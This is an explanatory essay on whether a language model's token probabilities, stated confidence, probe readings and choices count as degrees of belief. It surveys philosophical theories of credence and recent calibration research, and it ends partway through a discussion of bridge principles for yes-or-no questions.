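# Do a language model's token probabilities and internal states amount to degrees of belief?

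## What is a degree of belief, and which numbers in a language model might be one?

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, usually given as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 90% sure that it will rain tomorrow has a credence of 0.9 in that proposition. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, take a piece of text and compute how probable each possible next word is. Researchers read several numbers off these models and report them as the model's confidence. It is disputed whether any of these numbers is a credence in the sense in which a person has one, or only a useful statistic about the model's output.

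A single question can produce several numbers that might be a degree of belief. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use the example "Who directed Fight Club?". A researcher can ask the model how confident it is that David Fincher directed the film, and it may write "75%". The researcher can also ask the original question a hundred times and count the answers. If 95 of them name Fincher, that suggests a confidence of about 95%. A third method is to enter "Fincher directed Fight Club. True or False?" and look up the probability that the model gives to "True" as the next word, which might be 75%. These figures are invented, but one model could produce all of them about the same fact. Two more numbers could come from the probability of the exact reply "David Fincher" and from a reading of the network's internal activity.

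### Credence and chance

People hold some beliefs more confidently than others, although everyday talk treats belief as something a person either has or lacks. Titelbaum's *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* gives the example of a physicist who believes that nuclear fusion is a viable energy source and that her car will stop when she presses the brake. She bets her life on the brakes whenever she drives to work, but she would not bet her life on fusion. Later she reads about new difficulties with reactor design and still believes that fusion is viable, but less firmly. Degrees of confidence capture both the difference between her two beliefs and the change in one of them, which a plain list of her beliefs would leave out.

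A credence is about a proposition, which is the content a sentence expresses. "Fincher directed Fight Club" and "The director of Fight Club is Fincher" express the same proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* lays out the standard formal treatment, in which a proposition is a set of possible worlds, meaning all the ways things might be in which it is true. Sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds then express the same proposition, and a rational person has one credence in it, whatever the phrasing. Some philosophers think sentences are better objects of belief, because real people miss such equivalences.

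A credence of 0.5 that a coin falls heads is also different from the belief that the coin has a 50% chance of falling heads. Chance here is a property of the coin and its surroundings, whatever anyone thinks about them. The philosopher David Lewis illustrates the difference in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* with a coin tossed at noon. In the morning, a person who is sure that the coin is fair should have a credence of 0.5 in heads. In the afternoon, a reliable witness reports that it fell heads. The person is still sure that the chance just before noon was 50%, but their credence in heads should now be close to 1. *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* shows that credence and chance can also differ before the toss, by imagining a crystal ball that reliably shows the future.

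Lewis has another case in which the two numbers never meet. A person is unsure how the coin is biased, and is 27% confident that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% confident that it is 35%, and 51% confident that it is 80%. The credence in heads should then be

$$0.27 \times 0.50 + 0.22 \times 0.35 + 0.51 \times 0.80 = 0.62.$$

This person has a credence of 0.62 in heads while being certain that the chance of heads is some other number.

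In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction for language models. On their account, believing with 99% credence that Paris is in France means believing it very strongly, and involves no belief about chances. The two are easy to confuse in a language model because it both writes about probabilities and computes them. Asked for the chance that a fair coin lands heads, a model may put nearly all its probability on the reply "50%". If that probability reflects a credence at all, it is a credence near 1 that the chance of heads is 50%. Asked to guess how one particular toss came out, the model may divide its probability evenly between "heads" and "tails", which at least matches a credence of 0.5 in each outcome.

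Two people can also have the same credence but differ in how easily new evidence changes it. Lewis imagines someone who learns that a coin landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses but remains certain, perhaps unreasonably, that it is fair. That person's credence in heads should stay at 0.5. Someone who started at 0.5 because they knew nothing about the coin should raise their credence a lot after seeing the same record. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) applies the point to language models, where the same prediction can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and the difference shows only when new evidence comes in.

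### From text to probabilities

Software first cuts a language model's input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. An embedding layer turns each number into a vector, a long list of numbers, and tokens from similar contexts get similar vectors. The vectors then pass through a stack of blocks, in a design called a transformer. Each block recomputes the vector at every position using information from other positions in the text. These intermediate vectors are the model's hidden states. A final layer uses the last of them to compute a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, with higher logits for more likely next tokens.

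Logits can be negative and do not add up to anything in particular. A function called softmax converts them into probabilities. If $x_k$ is the logit of token $k$, and the vocabulary has $N$ tokens, the probability of token $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{x_i/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes them sum to 1. The result is the next-token distribution. $T$ is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. Suppose the vocabulary had only three tokens, and after "Who directed Fight Club?" their logits were 4 for "David", 2 for "Quentin" and 1 for "Sofia".

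| Temperature | David | Quentin | Sofia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.844 | 0.114 | 0.042 |
| 2 | 0.629 | 0.231 | 0.140 |

A low temperature sharpens the distribution and a high one flattens it, but the tokens' ranking stays the same. The network's computation is also the same in all three rows. So the model has no definite probability for "David" until someone chooses $T$, which makes it hard to treat that probability as a belief stored in the model. Keeling and Street suggest that the temperature used in training, typically 1, is the only non-arbitrary choice, because training fits the distribution at that setting.

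To generate text, software picks a token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. This process, called sampling, repeats until the reply ends. It might pick "David" first, then "Fincher". Many systems restrict which tokens can be picked. Top-p sampling, for instance, keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities together exceed a threshold $p$. With $p$ at 0.8, only "David" remains in the middle row of the table, so all of a hundred repetitions would begin with "David". Keeling and Street note that sampling without such restrictions, at a temperature of 1, avoids this particular distortion.

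The logits depend on the network's parameters, often hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, which get their first useful values in pretraining. An algorithm runs the network on existing text and imposes a penalty that grows as the probability the network gave to the actual next token shrinks. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, at a temperature of 1, it would be about 0.17 if the next token was "David" and about 3.17 if it was "Sofia". The algorithm then shifts every parameter slightly to lower the penalty. After a vast number of these steps, the model's probabilities come close to the frequencies with which tokens follow one another in the training text. A model at this stage is called a pretrained model, or base model.

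The assistants that people talk to have gone through a further stage, post-training. In one widely used form, human raters judge the model's replies, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that its replies earn higher predicted ratings. Raters may reward a reply for being helpful, concise or true. This changes the next-token probabilities, which Hofweber and colleagues describe as moving from what the model learned from its training text to what leads to a higher reward. A probability of 0.844 for "David" can therefore have a different origin in an assistant than in the pretrained model it was built from.

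### The candidates

Six quantities have been proposed as measures of a model's confidence, or could serve as one. One is string probability, the probability of an exact sequence of tokens. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) gives the formula, which multiplies the next-token probabilities together. If "David" has probability 0.844 and "Fincher" after it has 0.97, the string "David Fincher" has about 0.82. Long strings have tiny probabilities even when every token is likely. Fifty tokens at 0.8 each give about 0.000014. To remove this effect of length, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.8 for those fifty tokens.

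Assent probability is the probability that a model gives to answering "yes" when asked whether a proposition is true. Since some probability goes to replies that are neither yes nor no, Hofweber and colleagues divide the probability of assent by the combined probability of assent and dissent. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, the result is 0.75. In a common variant called P(True), the model judges an answer it proposed. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version in which the model answers with the single word "True" or "False", and applies the same division.

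To measure sampling agreement, researchers ask the model the same question many times and calculate the share of answers with the same meaning. To measure stated confidence, they ask the model for either a number between 0 and 1 or a phrase from a fixed scale. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses a scale in which "Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" means 0.9 to 1.0.

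A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's hidden states. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) averages the last layer's hidden states over the tokens of an answer and finds the weights that best predict whether the answer is correct. The probe's output is $s = \sigma(v \cdot h)$, where $h$ is the averaged and rescaled state, $v$ is the list of weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to one between 0 and 1. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) instead uses the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model answers, and trains its probe to predict whether ten sampled answers will disagree.

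The remaining candidate is a degree of belief inferred from choices. Ghosh and colleagues also let models answer or pass, with 1 point for a right answer, minus 2 for a wrong one and 0 for a pass. If a model has credence $c$ in its answer, its expected score from answering is $c - 2(1 - c) = 3c - 2$. To maximize its expected score, it should answer only when $c$ is above two thirds, so if it does maximize, each choice puts a bound on $c$. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) takes a broader approach, fitting a statistical model in which a single hidden quantity accounts for many of a language model's responses about the same case.

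Which of these a researcher can use depends on their access to the model. Probes require the hidden states, and string and assent probabilities require the token probabilities, which the companies behind many closed models do not release. Anyone who can send text to the model can use stated confidence, repeated answers and choices.

The candidates do not reliably agree. The five models that Ghosh and colleagues tested stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases. In 26.8% of those cases they passed when they had the option, although a credence of 0.9 would make answering worth 0.7 points on average. These models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters, but *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) also found a gap in a larger commercial system. DeepSeek Flash got 90.9% of 99 trivia questions right, but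 in a second call, with the answer fixed, it reported an average probability of 77.6% that it was right.

Researchers mostly judge confidence signals by two properties, calibration and discrimination. A signal is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the claims given 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well a signal separates right answers from wrong ones. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run average chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated over the years, but the forecasts don't separate rainy days from dry ones.

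### Why the question matters

For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether a model has credences. A hospital or law firm that wants to send doubtful answers to a human checker needs only a number that tracks errors, whatever its source. Keeling and Street consider whether talk of a model's confidence refers only to such a number, or is shorthand for token probabilities, and they reject both readings. They reject the shorthand reading because researchers speak of a model's confidence in propositions about the world, as well as its confidence that one token follows another. They reject the other because many researchers say they do this work to build honest systems, and that aim fits badly with accepting any well-calibrated number as the model's confidence.

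Honesty, as these researchers use the word, includes giving accurate information and being truthful about one's own internal state. Judging the second requires something to compare the model's words with. Suppose an assistant writes that it is 90% sure of an answer. As a report of its internal state, this is accurate if its credence is 0.9 and inaccurate if its credence is 0.6, whether or not the answer is right. If the assistant has no credence, the report is neither a true nor a false account of its confidence, because there is nothing for it to match, though it may still be useful or harmful to the reader.

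We cannot distinguish these cases by calibration alone. Stephanie Lin and colleagues pointed out in 2022, in a passage Keeling and Street quote, that a model could be calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. Keeling and Street think it is plausible but unproven that language models have credences, and they doubt that current methods would measure them correctly if they exist. How seriously to take those doubts depends on what a state must be like, or must do, to count as a credence.

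## What would a system need in order to have degrees of belief?

Philosophers disagree about what it means for a person to have a credence of 0.9 that it will rain. Some say it means the person would make certain bets or other choices. Others say it is an inner state that causes those choices, and a few hold that nobody can define credence in other terms. The disagreement rarely matters for people, because their choices, words and inner states usually go together, but it matters more for language models, which might have only some of these features.

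### Bets and preferences

In *Truth and Probability* (1926), the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey described the degree of a belief as, roughly, "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti tied it more closely to betting in 1937. Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, explains the idea with a bet that pays Sally one dollar if a proposition $p$ is true and nothing if it is false. If she is certain of $p$, the bet is as good as a dollar to her, and if she is certain that $p$ is false, it is worthless. In between, its value depends on her credence $P(p)$. With $U$ for utility, meaning how much she values something,

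$$U(\text{bet}) = P(p)\,U(\text{dollar}) + \big(1 - P(p)\big)\,U(\text{nothing}),$$

and solving for her credence gives

$$P(p) = \frac{U(\text{bet}) - U(\text{nothing})}{U(\text{dollar}) - U(\text{nothing})}.$$

Consider a bet that pays a dollar if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. If the bet's value to a person is two thirds of the way from the value of nothing to the value of a dollar, her credence in the claim is 2/3. For small sums, where value is nearly proportional to money, she would pay up to about 67 cents for the bet.

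Using the formula requires her utilities, and Ramsey found a way to measure them without first knowing her credences. He starts with a proposition whose truth she doesn't care about in itself. One gamble gives her a better prize if the proposition is true and a worse one if it is false, and a second gamble swaps the prizes. If she is indifferent between the two gambles, her credence in the proposition must be one half. Her preferences among other gambles on that proposition then show which outcomes she values halfway between two others.

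On the betting theory, a language model's credence in a claim is determined by the most it would pay for a bet on that claim. If a model will reliably pay up to 90 cents, but no more, for a bet that pays one dollar if Fincher directed Fight Club, its credence that he did is 0.9. The percentage it writes when asked how confident it is, and the probability it gives to "True", are at most indirect evidence of what it would pay.

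Offering a bet can change the degree of belief it is meant to measure. Eriksson and Rabinowicz (2013), in *The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief*, point out that a person's credence in a proposition can differ from their credence that it would be true if they bet on it. A runner who gives herself an even chance of finishing a race may train harder once she has money on it. A related problem arises whenever a language model is offered a bet, because the offer is text in the prompt and changes the hidden states the model computes from that point on.

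The American statistician Leonard Savage gave a more general theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which starts from preferences among all kinds of acts. An act assigns an outcome to every state the world might be in. For example, taking an umbrella leaves you dry but burdened if it rains, and merely burdened if it doesn't. Savage's axioms require, among other things, that preferences be transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Under another axiom, the sure-thing principle, a preference between two acts should depend only on the states where their outcomes differ. Keeling and Street summarize the resulting theorem: if a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, we can represent the person as maximizing expected utility with exactly one credence function and a utility function that is fixed except for its zero point and unit.

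Ramsey's 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief* replaced the psychological reading in his earlier essay and treated subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximize expected utility. Some later writers went further and treated credences as theoretical posits that are useful for describing behavior but have no mental state behind them. Lennertz (2025), in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*, doubts that Ramsey and de Finetti went that far. On the stricter view, whether a language model has credences depends on whether its choices are orderly enough, not on its internal states or how well calibrated its percentages are.

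But choices alone don't determine credences. Suppose someone is indifferent between receiving a dollar if it rains and receiving a dollar if it stays dry. Their credence in rain could be 0.5 if a dollar is worth the same to them in either case, or 0.25 if a dollar is worth three times as much to them when it rains, because $0.25 \times 3 = 0.75 \times 1$. For any set of choices, we can multiply the credence in each state by some positive factor, rescale the credences to sum to 1, and divide the utilities in each state by that state's factor without changing the ranking of the acts. Savage gets a single credence function only by assuming that an outcome has the same value in every state.

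Inferring a credence from a choice also requires an assumption about the decision rule. Someone who will pay at most 40 cents for a bet that returns one dollar on heads may have a credence of 0.4, or a credence of 0.5 and a dislike of risk. When a language model skips a question in a scored quiz, it may have a low credence in its answer, or training may have made it unusually averse to errors.

Elliott accepts that the betting formula is a poor definition of credence, but argues that it gets something fundamental right. Most rival decision theories add something to expected utility theory, such as a term for risk, and keep the formula or something close to it as a special case. This reply preserves the connection between credence and choice, but deciding between 0.25 and 0.5 in the rain example still takes another kind of evidence.

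The best-known counterexample, from the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, is a Zen monk who gazes across a valley and believes that Mount Everest, not K2, stands on the other side. He is indifferent among all things, so there is no point in asking him to bet. If such a monk is possible, a person can have credences without preferences. A common reply is that he would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott advises against relying on this reply, because complete indifference seems conceivable. He answers instead that the monk refutes only the view that credences are nothing more than a person's preferences at a given time, a view few people have held. On a looser theory, the monk can still count as believing that Everest is there, because he is in a state that would lead him to bet on it if he had ordinary desires.

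A pretrained language model may be more like the monk than any human is. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, doubt that models have preferences to measure. They also consider paying for accurate forecasts, which can measure a person's credences without bets. A person who announces a probability $x$ receives $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if the proposition is true and $1 - x^2$ if it is false. The expected payment is highest when people announce their actual credence. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 expects 79 cents from announcing 0.7 and 75 cents from announcing 0.9. But a language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about money if it could. A model may still act as if it wanted a high score, because training rewarded that. Whether this amounts to a preference is as hard to settle as whether the model has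 credences.

### Interpreting the whole agent

David Lewis asked in *Radical Interpretation* (1974) how the physical facts about a person could settle what the person believes, desires and means. On his account, the person's credences are those in the interpretation that makes the best sense of all these facts. The interpretation should represent the person's behavior as largely rational. It should also follow a principle of charity and attribute the beliefs that someone with the same evidence and training ought to have, including the mistakes we would have made in their place. Donald Davidson, who also defended charity, held that an interpreter has to begin by assuming that most of a person's beliefs are true.

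Under the principle of charity, 0.5 is the better interpretation in the rain example if the person has just read a forecast giving a 50% chance of rain and we know of no reason why money should be worth more to them in wet weather. For a language model, the evidence is its training text and its prompt. Its credence in a proposition is the one that best explains its answers, choices and stated confidence, given that evidence. Any number read off the model can be evidence for that credence, but no single number is the credence itself.

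*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) bases an experiment on a version of this view. Models judged 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a given player in the hidden-role game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two groups in a social science experiment had the higher average result. The researchers sent 16 different requests about each case, some for a probability or a rating of likelihood and others for a decision, sometimes with a stated threshold, penalties for each kind of error, or betting odds.

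The researchers then assumed that one hidden number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 responses to a case. For a yes-or-no decision $j$, they modeled the probability of "yes" as

$$\ln\frac{\Pr(\text{yes}_j)}{1-\Pr(\text{yes}_j)} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}.$$

Here $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ are constants for that request. Together they determine how high $z$ must be before "yes" becomes the more likely answer, and how sharp the switch is. The simple form is important because, with a flexible enough formula, a single number could encode any behavior.

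They inferred $z$ from a model's answers to the probability questions and used it to predict the decisions, and then did the reverse. They measured how often the predictions put responses in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. Highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made no detectable difference. For the most capable models, the predictions also stayed accurate on a domain or a way of framing the decision that the researchers had left out of the fitting.

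If credences are whatever best explains behavior, this is direct evidence that some models have them. The evidence covers only one yes-or-no question per case, so it doesn't show that a model's credences in related propositions fit together. The formula also lets a model switch to "yes" at the wrong threshold for the odds it was given, as long as it does so consistently. An interpreter also has to decide what counts as the agent. The inferred beliefs changed as a model reasoned through a case, so a credence may belong to a model at one point in one conversation, and not to the network's fixed parameters.

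### Inner states and primitive notions

A giant table listing a suitable reply to every possible prompt could make the same choices as a careful reasoner through a very different process. Philosophers who think the table would have no beliefs usually require credences to be inner states of the right kind. Functionalism identifies a mental state by its causal role, meaning what causes it and what effects it has. On this theory, a credence in rain is a state that a dark sky strengthens and that, together with a desire to stay dry, makes a person take an umbrella. Keeling and Street note that such a state could exist in neurons or in a computer, provided credences are computational states. Someone can accept this view of credences without thinking that a computer could be conscious.

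Functionalism can account for the monk, because his inner state can have the role of a credence even though he wants nothing. It also allows for roles that have little to do with choice, which the philosopher David Christensen has stressed. For example, a person's confidence affects how surprised they are by news and what else they come to believe.

A functionalist still has to explain what makes one state a stronger belief than another. Elliott argues that if one condition gives a person a credence of 0.5 and another gives them 0.6, the relation between the conditions should explain why the second belief is stronger. Elliott explains the difference through preferences, since the more strongly a person believes they will win a bet, the closer its value to them is to the value of the prize. On this view, preferences are essential to measuring credence, even if there is more to a credence than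 its effect on preferences.

On the functionalist theory, a language model's credence would be an internal state whose strength evidence in the prompt can raise or lower, and which changes the model's answers and choices to a matching degree. A probe's output could at best measure that state. The next-token distribution comes at the end of the computation, so it is more plausibly an effect of a credence than the credence itself.

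Eriksson and Hájek examine the betting theory and several theories based on preferences, including those of Ramsey and Lewis, and conclude that they all fail. They argue that degree of belief is a primitive concept, which we shouldn't try to define in other terms. In their view, it gets its content from its role in our best theory of rational belief and decision, much as "point" gets its content from its role in geometry. Bets, reports and brain scans can all be evidence of a degree of belief, but none of them defines it.

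*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a similar approach. It treats a model's credence as a hidden quantity that nobody can read off the network's weights, and tests whether the model's observed confidence is consistent with any coherent set of credences. One of its methods also assumes that the model samples answers in proportion to its credences in them. If the results are incoherent, either the credences are incoherent or that assumption is false. The approach can test a hypothesis about what a model's credences are like, but it assumes that the model has credences. We can leave the concept of belief undefined when we study people because we can start from clear cases of it, but we have no clear cases in language models.

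Lennertz defends another view, that a credence is a thought about evidential probability, which is how strongly the evidence supports a proposition. If so, a language model that represents a claim as 75% likely on its evidence, and relies on that in its answers, may have a credence of 0.75. Most philosophers reject this view, often because of cases like this one. A mathematician tells Amy that her package arrived if and only if a certain mathematical statement is true. Amy knows this evidence settles whether the package arrived, so the evidential probability is either 0 or 1, but she can't tell which. A credence of about 0.5 seems reasonable, yet she doesn't believe the evidential probability is 0.5. Lennertz replies that she can accept a probability of 0.5 as a guide to action without believing it is true.

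### Do scientists mean it, and are they right?

Keeling and Street ask which kind of credence researchers have in mind when they describe a model as 75% confident. They first claim that researchers generally mean it literally, since researchers run experiments to find out how confident a model is, which presupposes that there is a fact to find. If models have no credences, all these attributions fail, just as every claim about the height of the present king of France fails because France has no king.

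Keeling and Street also think that researchers mean inner states when they attribute credences to models, for two reasons. If credences were only summaries of choices, the natural evidence would be consistent choices, but researchers mostly rely on stated confidence and repeated answers. Researchers also hope to learn from a model's confidence how it processes information, which they couldn't learn from a summary of its choices. Keeling and Street think researchers suppose that these states are the same kind that people have. One group they quote compares models to two students who choose the same exam answer with different degrees of uncertainty.

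These reasons are weaker now than they were in 2024. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* relies on models' choices as well as their stated probabilities, and it sets aside whether the interpretationist theory is correct. Some researchers now attribute degrees of belief to models without claiming to have found an inner state.

Keeling and Street's second claim is that credences in models are plausible but unproven. They give little weight to a model's own reports, because it learned to imitate people who report credences. They find more promise in inference to the best explanation, which supports a hypothesis by showing that it explains the facts better than its rivals do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space using text commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It may manage this because it has internal states corresponding to degrees of confidence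 about where things are, or it may only have picked up statistical patterns in text that are good enough for the task.

Attributing a model's outputs to "statistical patterns" doesn't rule out credences unless the explanation also describes a mechanism that works without them. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we can't infer how a system works from what training optimized it to do. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, and we still track the truth about many things because doing so helped. Similarly, a model trained to predict text might form something like credences because they improve its predictions.

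Keeling and Street object more specifically to the evidence from probes. Probes can predict from a model's hidden states, better than chance, whether a sentence is true, but they could also do this if the states were desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth. Even a belief-like marker of truth might have only two settings, "true" and "false", with no degrees in between. The fitted $z$ in the 2026 experiment helps with this second problem, since one graded quantity predicts many different responses. It doesn't show that the network contains a state corresponding to $z$, so a functionalist would want someone to find that state and change it.

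Keeling and Street's third claim is that current methods may not track credences. Sampling is random, so a model that writes "95%" might have written "90%" on another run, and they conclude that a single report can't directly indicate a credence. That seems too strict if they mean to rule out reports as evidence, since a noisy thermometer still measures temperature. They allow that if most of a hundred reports fall between 93% and 97%, we could plausibly infer a credence near 95%, provided that the sampling settings don't distort the spread. But they think we still lack an account of why credences should show up in that spread. They see a further problem for token probabilities, which need a bridge principle, a rule that converts them into credences in propositions.

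### Four criteria for an internal state

In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed looking inside the model, partly because models showed limited behavior and didn't plan far ahead. Those reasons have weakened now that leading models play whole games of Werewolf against one another, but researchers still have a kind of access to a network's internals that nobody has to a brain's. They can record every hidden state, change one, and run the model again from exactly the same starting point. Herrmann and Levinstein set out four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to a greater or lesser degree. The better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

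The representation should first be accurate on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Credences are accurate if they score well under a rule that rewards honest probabilities, such as the payment scheme above. This requirement rules out internal features that have little to do with truth, and so can't explain why the model succeeds. But a feature that merely coincides with truth on the test sentences, such as being easy to verify online, can still pass. An earlier study by the two philosophers shows how easily a probe can pick up such a feature. They took probes that had been highly accurate on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and retested them on sentences that contained "not". On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences.

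To be coherent, credences must roughly obey the rules of probability and stay the same when a sentence is reworded without changing its meaning. This rules out features that respond to surface wording. If a model gives very different credences to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup", it is hard to say what it believes about the cup. The representation should also cover compound sentences, so that a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" also works for the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but the credences in "even" and "odd" should sum to 1. However, features other than truth also pass this test. For example, whether most Westerners believe a sentence may follow nearly the same logical pattern as whether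 it is true.

Uniformity means that the same method of reading the representation works for cities, numbers and people. A model lacks uniformity if it tracks truth separately for each topic, and there is some evidence that models do this. A 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in a model's hidden states that separates true from false can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because a scattered representation would be hard for us to find and use. It seems less essential to credence than the other three requirements, since a person whose brain stored beliefs about cities and numbers in different formats would still have beliefs about both.

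Finally, the model has to use the representation, in a way appropriate for a belief, to work out what to write. This rules out information that a probe can extract but that doesn't affect the model's output. Researchers can test for use by changing the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Suppose a model advises someone to take an umbrella in the rain. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward "false", and it then recommends a newspaper instead, the model was probably using that state to choose its advice. More complicated cases are harder to judge, because the effect of a belief depends on what the system is trying to do. For example, a liar can use the same true belief to deceive people more effectively that an honest adviser would use to give better advice.

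The criteria apply to all-or-nothing beliefs as well as to credences, so a representation could meet them without having degrees. To show that a representation has degrees, researchers would have to change its strength by different amounts and find that larger changes in strength produce larger changes in the model's choices. Herrmann and Levinstein also leave open how a model's beliefs at different times should be related, for instance before and after it reads new evidence during a conversation.

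### The theories and their evidence

| Theory | What a model's credence would be | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betting dispositions | The price at which the model would bet on a proposition | Stable prices across many offers and stakes | A well-calibrated stated confidence |
| Representation by preferences | The credence function that fits its choices | Choices that satisfy axioms like Savage's, with utilities that don't depend on the state | An accurate probe |
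| Interpretation of the whole agent | The degree of belief that makes best sense of its behavior and evidence | One degree that predicts many kinds of answers and decisions | Any single confidence signal |
| Functional role | A graded inner state that responds to evidence and guides output | Changes to the state that shift answers and choices by matching amounts | A probe that reads information the model doesn't use |
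| Primitive notion | A degree of belief, with no further definition | Reports, choices and internal readings that fit a good theory of belief and decision | Any one test taken as a definition |
| Thought about evidential probability | A thought about how strongly the evidence supports a proposition | An internal representation of likelihood that guides answers and choices | A percentage that imitates human writing |

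## Can the probability of a string be turned into a credence in a proposition?

The probability of the string "David Fincher" after "Who directed Fight Club?" is about what the model will write, whereas a credence that Fincher directed the film is about the film. We could treat the string's probability as confidence in a proposition about text. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026), for instance, turns a next-token prediction into the proposition that the token is a valid continuation of the text so far. But a valid continuation can be false, as in a novel, so researchers need a bridge principle to get from token probabilities to confidence about the world.

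### Why a string's probability is not a credence

The simplest method, using the string's probability as the credence, fails because that probability falls as words are added, whereas adding words to a claim can leave its credence unchanged or raise it. Anyone who believes the capital of France is Paris should be at least as confident that it is Paris or Lyon, but a model is much less likely to reply "Paris or Lyon" than "Paris".

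Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that correcting for length with the geometric mean assumes that longer answers are no more uncertain than short ones, which is only sometimes true. The corrected scores can also violate the rules of probability. Suppose two mutually exclusive answers, each two tokens long, have probabilities of 0.64 and 0.36. Their geometric means are 0.8 and 0.6, which add up to 1.4, so they can't be coherent credences in the two answers.

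Unusual wording also lowers a string's probability. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) asked GPT-3, an early large model from OpenAI, for the most populous nation in North America. It gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", "Canada" had the higher probability, even though the model had the same information about the two populations.

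Holtzman and colleagues call the cause "surface form competition". "USA" and "United States" express the same answer, but the model can write only one of them at a given point, so they share a fixed total of probability. One of their examples is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The only sensible option is "whirlpool bath", but the model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't on the list.

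They tested this explanation by reversing the order of cause and effect. After "The bar closed because", the continuations "it was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" had log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, so the second was about fifty times less likely. They then put each reason first and measured the probability of the same ending, that the bar closed. Both log-probabilities were about −12, so the difference in wording no longer mattered when there was only one string to score.

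For questions that can't be reversed, they divide the probability of an answer $y$ after the question $x$ by its probability after a neutral phrase $x_0$, such as "because":

$$\frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_0)}.$$

A rare phrase has a low probability in both places, so its rarity largely cancels out in the ratio. On a set of science questions called OpenBookQA, choosing the answer with the highest ratio raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model from 33.2% to 58.0%. The ratio can rank answers, but it can't be a credence in any of them because it can exceed 1.

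*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) limits the competition by putting the answer options in the prompt, which moves probability onto them. Synonyms can hold only the probability that the listed answers leave over. If "whirlpool bath" has 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, synonyms of "puddle" could add at most 0.10, bringing its total to 0.45, still less than "whirlpool bath". With the options in the prompt, two solved examples and models trained to follow instructions, competition could have changed the chosen answer in at most 5% of cases. But accuracy didn't always improve, and it fell for some models trained only to predict text.

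A true sentence can be unlikely to appear in text even when no paraphrases compete with it. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, cite evidence that language models are biased towards describing bananas as green. This is probably because people seldom mention the color of a yellow banana. Wagner and Abend point out that the probabilities of words would match those of events only if the training text reported events faithfully and as often as they happen. Adding up the probabilities of paraphrases doesn't help here, because the bias comes from what people choose to mention.

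### Three rules for yes-or-no questions

A direct question makes the truth of a claim relevant to the reply, even if people rarely bring the claim up themselves. This is the idea behind three bridge principles that Keeling and Street examine. Let $s_X$ be a prompt that asks the model to affirm or deny a proposition $X$. The simple principle equates the model's credence in $X$ with the probability of one token:

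$$cr(X) = p(\text{Yes} \mid s_X).$$

The principle gives "Yes" a special status that it doesn't deserve, since "yes", "sure" and "absolutely" are affirmative as well. The additive principle therefore sums over the set $C_{\text{Yes}}$ of all tokens that mean the same as "Yes":

$$cr(X) = \sum_{t \in C_{\text{Yes}}} p(t \mid s_X).$$

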